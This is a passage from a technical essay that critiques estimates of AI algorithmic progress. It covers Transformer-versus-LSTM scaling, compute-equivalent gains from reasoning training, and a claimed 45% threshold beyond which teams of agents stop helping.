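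The formula also clarifies a distinction drawn more loosely in Josephson (2025), *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter. Josephson called an advance compute-dependent if it brings little or no benefit at low compute, and compute-independent if the benefit appears early and "continue[s] or accelerate[s]". Josephson's team put the Transformer in the compute-dependent group, with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 7.9 times in tiny models that then accelerated, which fits the compute-independent group at least as well. Josephson's team had tested components on a single model of about 165 million parameters, so those tests cannot show whether a gain is constant across model sizes. In that model, three compute-independent changes together were equivalent to about 3.5 times the compute.

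A gain can also depend on compute without a change of exponent. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) led developers to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training text should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the later recipe was correct and derived a formula for how much compute the switch saves. It gives a factor of 2.6 at 10^16 operations, almost exactly 1 at 10^19, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. Someone could therefore conclude that the gain shrinks with compute, doesn't exist, or grows, depending on the range they tested.

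### The pace of progress depends on the reference

Suppose a developer builds Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, and trains a bigger one every year but changes nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues treat that design as a constant 2-fold gain over an ordinary Transformer, so the developer's algorithms show no improvement when measured against ordinary Transformers, though they improve every year when measured against LSTMs. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the trend Gundlach and colleagues use, the constants above give annual growth of 48% in f and 73% in g. An earlier version of their paper put the figure at 63%.

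Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, used this growing gain to criticize Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Byrnes argued that if Transformers beat LSTMs by some factor in 2018 and by ten times that factor in 2025, the method would yield a tenfold improvement even if nobody had changed the algorithms. Byrnes guessed that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, added up to less than a factor of ten.

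A commenter on the essay doubted that the method would make this mistake, because after 2018 the dataset contains many models trained at different dates with different amounts of compute. If later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the method should find no progress. That is right in principle, but compute and date rose together, as the commenter also noted, so the data separate their effects poorly. Byrnes replied that the procedure contained no error but that its result is easy to misunderstand.

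In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho wrote that almost all existing estimates of software progress, including Ho's own, had been misleading, partly because they ignored this effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already raised the possibility that compute requirements fall faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21, but its dataset was too small to test this, and its estimates assume the same rate at both scales.

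### The floor and the long extrapolation

The value of 1.9 is a reasonable assumption. When Gundlach and colleagues estimated the floor as part of the fit, they got a value close to 1.9 for all three trained designs, and other research groups have found values from 1.68 to 2.01 on similar text.

Within the tested range, the choice of floor makes little difference. With the Transformer's exponent fixed at 0.093, reducing the total loss from 5.3 to 4.4 takes 27 times the compute if the floor is 1.9 and 20 times if it is 1.6. The choice matters much more near the floor, where going from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about 1,700 times the compute with the higher floor and 11 times with the lower one. Gundlach and colleagues refitted everything with floors between 1.6 and 2.2 and found that the extrapolated totals moved far less than when they varied the exponents.

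The exponents matter so much because the lines are extended so far. At the compute of 2023 models, they give a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM (6,930-fold in the earlier version of the paper). The switch to a Kaplan Transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a log scale. The two exponents differ by only 0.026. If that gap is 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still match the measured losses at 10^16 operations, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The two compute-dependent changes account for most of the progress in every variant, so that conclusion is much more certain than the size of the total gain.

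Even the factor of 29 probably relies on some extrapolation. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM used about 10^17 operations, while the fitted line reaches a loss of 2.5 above the floor only at about 8 × 10^17. Ho objected to the much longer extrapolation, up to 10^23, because the dependence on compute might change over that range.

The uncertainties on the fitted exponents are at most 0.001, but they are little evidence that the LSTMs were as good as they could have been. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on training LSTMs at increasing sizes, and they accept that better settings could narrow the gap or change the exponent. Two older results make a real difference in exponents more plausible. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found that LSTMs and another recurrent design improved with more data at almost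 exactly the same rate, so the choice between these older designs had not changed the slope. Droppo and Elibol found that Transformers improved more steeply than LSTMs in speech modelling.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reported that LSTMs did as well as Transformers on tokens early in a passage but did worse on later ones. Modern models process passages far longer than 128 tokens, so the experiment may understate the Transformer's advantage in ordinary use.

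These findings do not apply to every LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared Transformers with a modernised LSTM, which matched or beat them in training loss for the same compute. The Transformer's gain over that model would be 1 or less.

### What the small models leave out

Commenters on Byrnes's essay listed many innovations that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including newer optimizers, ways to handle longer texts, and reinforcement learning. One of the researchers replied that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023 because its aim was to account for Ho and colleagues' estimate for those years.

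Some of the supposedly constant gains may also grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found the gain from the mixture-of-experts design rises with compute. One estimated a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations, and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20. If the gain does rise, the factor of 2 is too low for large models, and the compute-dependent share of progress is even bigger.

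Better training data is the main rival explanation. Ho thinks both played a part, but notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which an algorithm whose gains depend on compute cannot easily explain. Comparing losses cannot separate the two explanations, because models trained on different text have different lowest achievable losses.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, therefore used ten easy benchmarks. It combined the best-known public model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 operations of training. Better recipes gave a gain of 3.7, and better data gave a gain of 12. The small gain from recipes agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that post-2017 components add little.

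The article describes the two gains as mostly independent because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in scores need not multiply in compute, and these two gains are not independent when measured in compute. The joint gain of 1.57x per year compounds to about 15x over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44x.

Data gains may also shrink as compute grows. The article suggests that small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have so little capacity, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering helps at low compute but not at high compute.

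The practical dispute is about what happens if compute stops growing. Using the paper's earlier numbers, Forethought calculated that progress from 2017 to 2025 cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 21,400 with the historical growth in compute, but by a factor of 155 with compute fixed at 10^18 operations. The compute needed therefore halved every 7 months in the first case and every 13 in the second, where most of the progress still came from the switch to Transformers. Some readers of *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the researchers' summary on LessWrong, concluded that AI systems improving their own software could not make much progress without more hardware. Another reader argued instead that if two discoveries produced 91% of the gains, a third could be just as large. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such discoveries come.

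Forethought adds that a gain rising with compute also becomes easier to find. At 10^18 operations, a badly built Transformer might perform worse than a carefully tuned LSTM. But once the gap has grown to a thousandfold, even an implementation that loses 90% of the advantage would beat the LSTM by a factor of 100.

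## Reasoning training: one improvement, different sizes on different tests

Unlike the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, reasoning training starts from an existing model, so it counts as an enhancement. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in maths and programming, and has it write many attempts at each. A program checks the final answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful kinds of reasoning more likely.

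A model trained this way can also make good use of longer thinking. It may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and many developers let users set the limit. The training happens once, while longer thinking uses more compute on every question. A reasoning model's score reflects both its training and how long it was allowed to think.

### Epoch AI's estimates

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. In August 2025, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, estimated how much more pre-training compute the ordinary model GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pre-training compute to ordinary models from one family, such as the GPT series. They then used the curve to estimate the compute-equivalent gain, starting from the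 ordinary model on which the developer had probably based the reasoning model.

On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, Ho and Berg estimated that o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to about 9 times as much compute. They repeated the calculation on two maths tests, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with other OpenAI models. They also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

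The same model could gain quite different amounts on different tests. With a thinking limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while the Claude models gained more on MATH Level 5.

Ho and Berg thought reasoning training was plausibly a bigger improvement than the Transformer, at least on these tests. The comparison is loose, because the Transformer's gain grows with compute and Gundlach and colleagues measured it in prediction loss, not test scores.

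### From a score to an amount of compute

A straight-line fit converts every extra percentage point into the same factor of compute, but on an S-shaped curve the factor depends on where the points fall. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds of a correct answer. Going from 50% to 52% adds 0.08 to the log-odds, which is equivalent to using 10^(0.08/2), or about 1.1, times as much compute. Going from 96% to 98% adds 0.71, which is equivalent to using 10^(0.71/2), or about 2.3, times as much.

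These figures assume that the curve levels off at 100%. If it levels off at a lower limit A, perhaps because the answer key contains errors, ln(p/(A − p)) replaces the ordinary log-odds. The table varies only A and keeps the slope at 2.

| Upper limit of the curve | Gain from 50% to 52% | Gain from 96% to 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 98.5% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| 98.1% | 1.1 | 34 |
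| 97% | 1.1 | undefined |

The limit hardly affects the estimate in the middle of the range, but near the top, lowering it by less than two points raises the estimate from 2.3 to 34. If the enhanced model scores above the limit, the gain is undefined. The analyst can raise the limit until the score fits, but then the curve depends partly on the enhanced model's score, even though it is supposed to describe unenhanced models.

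The limit is hard to estimate from weaker models' scores. Reinforcement learning researchers have the same difficulty when they plot scores against training compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve with an upper limit as one of its parameters. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that most of their runs were too short to show where the curve would level off, so they fitted straight lines instead.

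Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the same two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Over the first 200 steps the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, so a good fit there did not show which shape a run would later follow. They then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on maths and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted.

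### Three curves through the same scores

A separate dataset from Epoch AI lists scores and estimated training compute for dozens of models. Above 10^24 operations, scores rise by about 12 points on GPQA Diamond and about 17 points on MATH Level 5 for each tenfold increase in compute.

In the same data, OpenAI's o1-preview beats the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 21 points on both tests (70% against 49% on GPQA Diamond, 68% against 47% on MATH Level 5). By these slopes, 21 points correspond to 56 times the compute on GPQA Diamond and 17 times on MATH Level 5.

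The shape of the curve also matters. Three Llama models in the dataset, trained with 7.2 × 10^23, 7.9 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 operations, scored 30%, 45% and 51% on GPQA Diamond. The next table uses three fits to these scores: a straight line, an S-shaped curve that starts from 0%, and one that starts from 25%, the score from guessing among four options. Each fit passes within four percentage points of every score, which is not much more than the noise in the data. The baseline is GPT-4o's 49%.

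| Score of the enhanced model | Straight line | S-shaped, from 0% | S-shaped, from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 49 | 9 |
| 80% | 320 | 530 | 30 |
| 90% | 2,100 | 19,000 | 160 |

The straight line and the first S-shaped curve agree almost exactly at 70%, because an S is nearly straight around its middle, but their estimates differ by a factor of nine at 90%. The curve that starts from 25% gives much smaller gains throughout. It treats most of the weakest model's 30% as guessing, so the real improvement from that model to the strongest one is larger, and added compute appears to improve performance more.

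The 9 in the last column matches Ho and Berg's estimate for o1, but with three data points the match could easily be luck. A better reason to prefer that curve is that a model guessing at random does score about 25%.

### Which way the errors push

Ho and Berg called their own estimates "highly uncertain" and listed several problems. The problems do not all push in the same direction.

Newer models usually have both more compute and better pre-training methods, but the fitted curve is based on compute alone. It therefore includes the gains from better methods, which makes it too steep and the estimated gain from reasoning too low. The effect can be large. Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B have the same estimated training compute in Epoch AI's data, but they score 22% and 39% on MATH Level 5. On the overall trend, a 17-point difference corresponds to ten times the compute.

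Errors in matching each reasoning model to its starting point probably push the estimate up. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had other improvements besides reasoning training, the estimate includes them. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, in which case part of o3's gain comes from the better starting model.

Reasoning models also write more. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. The estimate therefore overstates what the training alone achieved. It is a fairer measure of what a user can get from the model, but it depends on the thinking limit, and larger limits tended to give larger gains.

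Fitting a curve to only a few models does not consistently bias the estimate up or down, but it makes the slope uncertain, and as with HotpotQA, a small error in the slope can change the estimate a great deal. The Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families had too little data to fit a curve.

The choice of tests makes the estimate too high for ordinary work, because benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning training. Ho and Berg examined every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had scores for matched pairs and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them. Reasoning models gained little on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on a creative-writing benchmark. On tests like these, the compute-equivalent gain is about 1.

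The number of attempts can also change whether training appears to help. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on the share of problems solved in one attempt and at least once in 1,024 attempts. Usually, especially in maths, the one-attempt share rose and the 1,024-attempt share fell. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the Qwen3 model rarely solved before this training, the one-attempt share rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt share from 34% to 51%. Someone who can easily check answers and try many times may therefore get worse results from training that helps other users.

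### Better training or longer thinking

Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first without extended thinking and then with it. The two effects were roughly equal, so a tenfold total gain would be the product of about a threefold gain from each.

The training gain in this comparison includes some gains from longer answers, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more even with extended thinking off. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the two models at the same number of tokens and found that the older model scored only slightly below the newer model's trend. He concluded that reasoning training produced most of the gain by letting the model use chains of thought about 30 times longer.

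Ord then compared the gains from more thinking and more reinforcement learning, using a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. The charts show scores on AIME, a maths competition, against the logarithm of compute. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute for thinking, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much for reinforcement learning. The second slope is about half the first, so going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take about four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute.

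A tenfold increase adds about twice as much for thinking as for reinforcement learning on either measurement scale. In points, it adds 30 for thinking and 16.5 for reinforcement learning, a ratio of 1.8. In log-odds, it adds 1.39 and 0.69, a ratio of 2.0.

Ord also checked the result against other OpenAI charts. One shows the score on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 matched o1's scores using about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other tests, which fits the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3.

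To compare these with pre-training, Ord used two earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much thinking is worth about 100 times as much training. Given the slopes above, a million times as much reinforcement learning is then worth about 100 times as much pre-training compute, and ten times as much is worth about 2.2 times.

That took little extra compute while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total. In Ord's example, going from o1 to o3 raised the total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord's argument about diminishing returns is therefore mostly about the growing amount of compute that each tenfold increase takes. The gain from each increase may stay the same.

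Epoch AI replied in February 2026, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, that the evidence on reinforcement learning was thin because it rested on slopes read from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its compute axis. Ord had also reproduced a later version of the chart that included the numbers. The reply's more important objection is that better algorithms can steepen the slope. In one study, at much lower compute than o1, a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. If OpenAI's slope doubled, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100.

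The reply agreed that longer thinking accounts for much of the benefit, but disputed that it would stay so expensive. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard maths test, took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning could grow cheaply by about another tenfold before it matched pre-training, with a further tenfold affordable after that. He expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards, more than in 2026. He also warned that reasoning training improves only skills that have checkable rewards and that companies care about, so benchmark gains are now weaker evidence about other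 abilities than they used to be.

### Does a larger base model gain more?

Ho and Berg compared different tests and different model pairs, but they did not apply the same reasoning training to base models of different sizes. Epoch AI's list of its publications on the subject, *AI software progress*, included no newer version of their estimate as of September 2026. Other researchers have compared gains across models, but they measured those gains in scores rather than in compute-equivalent terms.

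Some of the evidence comes from switching a model's thinking mode on and off, which measures the value of longer thinking in a model that has already had reasoning training. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical events, found gains of 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model. Among the models that benefited, stronger ones gained more points.

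The trend does not hold on every kind of test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models on factual knowledge. Thinking improved scores in 18 pairs, and the change across all 30 averaged 2.3 points, ranging from −11.0 to 17.3. The benefit was greatest on moderately hard questions and vanished on the hardest, presumably because the models had not stored those facts. Some losses occurred because models declined to answer more often when they thought first.

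Two other comparisons are more informative because one model's interval lies inside the other's, so the result holds on every measurement scale.

| Test | Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-4B | 41.7% | 55.9% | 14.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 39.3% | 62.0% | 22.7 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5-mini | 22.0% | 47.1% | 25.1 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 14.6% | 64.9% | 50.3 |

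The Qwen scores come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The baselines differ by only about five of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, and their order could reverse in another run. Even if the baselines were equal, the larger model would still pass the interval test.

The GPT-5 scores come from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), which used FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several sources. GPT-5 passes the interval test, but its low baseline is misleading. With minimal thinking it answered only 10.4% of questions wrongly, so it must have declined to answer about three-quarters of them. GPT-5-mini answered 61.9% wrongly and declined far fewer. Part of GPT-5's 50-point gain therefore comes from answering more of the questions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5 gained 21.3 points and GPT-5-mini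 7.1, but GPT-5 scored higher in both conditions, so on some measurement scale GPT-5-mini would show the larger gain.

Shen and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of base models of different sizes, though in chess. They pre-trained small models, with 20 to 680 million parameters, on records of human games, varying the amount of pre-training, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added more points to models pre-trained on more games. With the same number of games, larger models also improved slightly faster, but size mattered less than the amount of pre-training.

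On easy puzzles, the strongest models approached the top score and their slopes shrank, so Shen and colleagues based their main analysis on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. This removes the ceiling effect but may leave a floor effect, which would favour the models that started higher. They found a similar result on maths problems when they compared 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model with different amounts of pre-training.

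Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered a much wider range of sizes. They used the same reinforcement learning on maths problems to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and later Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. The logarithm of the error rate fell linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. The line grew steeper with model size, but more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters.

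In this unit, a steeper line means that each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the remaining errors, but not necessarily that it adds more points. If a small model's error rate falls from 80% to 72% and a large one's from 40% to 34%, the large model loses a larger share of its errors (15% against 10%), but the small model gains more points (8 against 6) and more log-odds (0.44 against 0.26). The findings that larger models learn more efficiently and that this advantage levels off are therefore about error rates.

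The results also depended on the subject. Training on maths reduced errors on maths tests ranging from easy to very hard, but barely improved scores in programming and science. On logic puzzles, the larger models got worse.

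## Teams of agents and the claimed 45% threshold

Running several copies of a model as a team is an enhancement that needs no extra training. Each copy can use tools, and the copies divide a task or attempt it in parallel, then combine their results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) concluded that a team stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The threshold is a score on a test, so the same model can be above 45% on one test and below it on another, although the 2026 title refers only to the capability of models.

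The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks: web research (BrowseComp-Plus), financial analysis (Finance Agent), crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft), office tasks (Workbench), software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench). Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents work separately and a last step joins their outputs without checking them.
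- In a centralized team, an orchestrator gives work to three agents and reviews what they return.
- In a decentralized team, three agents discuss the task over three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message each other.

Anthropic had withdrawn one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

The results varied widely. Centralized teams raised the average score on Finance Agent from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Independent teams cut the average on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. The gain was larger than the loss in relative terms but smaller in percentage points (28.2 against 39.8). Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average relative change was −0.3%.

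Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the tasks. Agents can separately study a company's filings, the regulatory news and the effects on its operations, and an orchestrator can then combine their findings. A single agent can craft a diorite wall in only three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did anything useful.

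### Where the 45% comes from

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's score from 19 terms. The ones that produce the threshold are the number of agents N (on a logarithmic measurement scale), the single-agent baseline B, and their product:

score = … + 0.040 N + 0.250 B − 0.236 (B × N)

N and B are standardised, so B = 1 means a baseline one standard deviation above the average. Adding one unit of N changes the predicted score by 0.040 − 0.236 B, which is zero at B = 0.17. The researchers convert this value of B to a raw baseline of about 45%.

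The 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the −0.236 were exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.66 above it. If the standard deviation is about 20 points, that range is almost 20 points wide. The calculation also changes only the number of agents, but switching from one agent to a team also changes the overhead and the spread of errors, which have separate terms in the regression.

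The product term was no longer significant under a stricter test. Results on the same benchmark tend to rise and fall together, so the 260 configurations are not 260 independent pieces of evidence. A cluster-robust test accounts for this by treating each benchmark as one group. With only six groups, the product term's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105. The baseline's own coefficient, 0.250, remained significant (p = 0.004), but it is positive and shows only that scores are higher where a single agent's score is higher. Kim and colleagues nevertheless present it as confirmation that the benefits of teams saturate.

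With only six groups, a p-value of 0.105 does not show that the effect is absent. A related term was significant in the cluster-robust test (p = 0.030). It indicates that the types of team that spread errors most lose more when the baseline is high. This fits the general claim, but the term is not used in the 45% calculation.

The threshold terms add little predictive power. A model using only general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in configurations left out of the fit, and the full model explained 37.3%. The full model ranked worst of the four that the researchers compared on AIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters, though they describe that model as the best.

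### Losses are not a ceiling effect

A ceiling effect does not explain the claimed 45% threshold, though it often explains gains that shrink as baselines rise. A model scoring 45% can still gain 55 points, and gains in points tend to be largest near the middle of the range. A score limit can also reduce a gain to zero, but it cannot turn it into a loss, and a loss remains a loss on every order-preserving scale.

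Kim and colleagues describe both "diminishing" and "negative" returns above the threshold. Only the negative returns, which are common in their data, have this protection. As a check, they compared the single agent with the best of the four teams in 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. In 15 of the 16, the team won if the single agent's baseline was below 45% and did not win if it was 45% or higher.

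The wins below 45% are weak evidence, because each score came from only 20 tasks and the best of four noisy scores will often beat a fifth even if all five systems are equally good. The losses above 45% are the strongest evidence for the original claim. Picking the best team should have helped there too, yet the best team still lost in six of seven pairings. If we average the four teams instead, they lose in all seven, by 5 to 25 points, and win in only six of the nine pairings below 45%.

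### A false slope from noise in the baseline

The location of the threshold is less certain, because noise in the baseline can by itself make gains appear to shrink as the baseline rises. Suppose four models would each solve 50% of all possible tasks, alone or in a team, and we test them on 20 tasks. The single agents' scores will have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. For simplicity, we assume the teams all score exactly 50%.

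| Model | Alone | In a team | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| B | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| C | 55% | 50% | −5 |
| D | 60% | 50% | −10 |

The teams made no difference, although they seem to help weak models and hurt strong ones, with a threshold at 50%. Chance lowered Model A's baseline by 10 points when it worked alone, which raised its measured gain by the same amount.

In general, let the measured baseline be t + e, where t is the true rate and e the error. If the true gain is a constant g and the team's own error is u, the team scores t + g + u, so the measured gain is g + u − e. The error e raises the baseline and lowers the gain. A regression of gain on baseline will then have an expected slope of

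−V(e) / (V(t) + V(e))

where V(e) is the variance of the errors and V(t) the variance of the true baselines. With 20 tasks, V(e) is about 125 for scores near 50%. If the true baselines have a standard deviation of 20 points, the false slope is −0.24, and if they have one of 10 points, it is −0.56.

A regression line always passes through the average of the data, so if the average gain is close to zero, any downward line crosses zero close to the average baseline. The single-agent averages on the six benchmarks have a mean of 45.5%, and the average effect of teams was close to zero. The line would therefore cross zero near 45% even if the downward trend were an artefact.

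Kim and colleagues predicted scores rather than gains, but the same problem arises. In a single-agent row of their data, the score to be predicted is the baseline or part of it, so the two share random error, which they do not in a team row. The baseline will therefore look more strongly related to performance for one agent than for several, which produces a negative product term.

The scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench allow a rough estimate of how much of the decline in gains comes from noise in the baselines. On SWE-bench Verified, the nine models' baselines ran from 5% to 80%, and the four teams' average gain fell by 0.52 points for each extra point of baseline. Sampling error can account for at most about 13% of the variance in those baselines, and removing it leaves a slope of about −0.45, so the decline is mostly real. On Terminal-Bench, baselines ran only from 15% to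 60%, and noise could account for up to 36% of their variance. Removing that much changes the slope from −0.44 to −0.12, so the decline there could be mostly noise.

### Different baselines, different benchmarks

Much of the variation in baselines comes from the benchmarks, which also differ in many other ways. The table shows averages over models, with the kind of team that did best on each benchmark.

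| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 34.7% | 2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0% | 0.6 |
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 |
| Workbench | 62.9% | 66.4% | 3.5 |

Teams gained on all three benchmarks with baselines below 45%, but they also gained on Workbench, which had the highest baseline. Without Finance Agent and PlanCraft, there is no trend. Those two benchmarks differ in their baselines but also in whether a task splits into parts, and Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to the second difference.

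Results within one benchmark separate the two explanations better. On Finance Agent, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone, just above the threshold, and 79% in centralized teams. The figures for the three companies do not quite match the overall average of 63.1%, but even if the whole discrepancy came from OpenAI's figures, its models would still have gained about 5 points. Teams can apparently still help when a single agent scores above 45%, if the task splits well.

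Three newer models that Kim and colleagues left out of the regression give some evidence that the baseline matters. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash all score 75 on a general index of capability. On BrowseComp-Plus they scored 45%, 36% and 34% alone, and 48%, 50% and 48% in their best teams. GPT-5.2, which had the highest baseline, gained 3 points, and the other two gained 14 each. General capability, as the index measures it, cannot explain that difference, because all three models have the same score. The regression was less accurate here in predicting the best team design, since it favored hybrid teams for all three models and they were best for none.

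### How communication could create a threshold

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out a simple mechanism that would make teams help at low baselines and hurt at high ones. Agents answer a question, read each other's answers and may change their own. Let p be the share of agents that are right at first, r the probability that communication corrects a wrong agent, and w the probability that it misleads a right one. A share 1 − p can improve and a share p can get worse, so the change in accuracy is

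gain = (1 − p)r − pw = r − p(r + w)

The gain is zero at p = r/(r + w), positive below that and negative above. If r is 0.09 and w is 0.11, the threshold is 45%, so agents that start at 20% gain 5 points and agents that start at 70% lose 5. Each round moves agents a fifth of the remaining distance towards 45%, so those that start at 70% go to 65%, then 61%, then about 58%.

In this mechanism, model size matters only if it changes r or w. With the same r and w, a large model would gain from discussion on a hard test where it scores 30% and lose on an easier one where it scores 70%. If larger models were harder to mislead and w fell to 0.03, the threshold would rise to 75%. Checking the proposed changes would also lower w. If software tests blocked nine out of ten harmful changes, w would fall from 0.11 to 0.011 and the threshold would rise to 89%.

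The values 0.09 and 0.11 are illustrative. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the ratio r/w as 0.82, chosen to reproduce the 45% threshold, and says it is not a measurement. Nobody has published r and w for the teams that Kim and colleagues ran.

Measuring r and w would take care, because random variation in the model's answers can also produce an apparent threshold. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and on a second attempt 10 wrong answers become right and 10 right answers become wrong by chance. Then r appears to be 10/40 = 0.25 and w appears to be 10/60 = 0.17, which gives a threshold of 60%, the accuracy the agents already had. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore recommends a control group of agents that answer again without reading any messages.

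*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) reports a similar result when messages lose information. In a small case of its model, three agents answer a yes/no question independently, each answer has a 15% chance of arriving reversed, and the majority decides. If each agent is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 60.4% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 87.6% of the time. The break-even point is 77%. If 20% of the answers arrive reversed, the vote is worse than one agent at every accuracy above chance.

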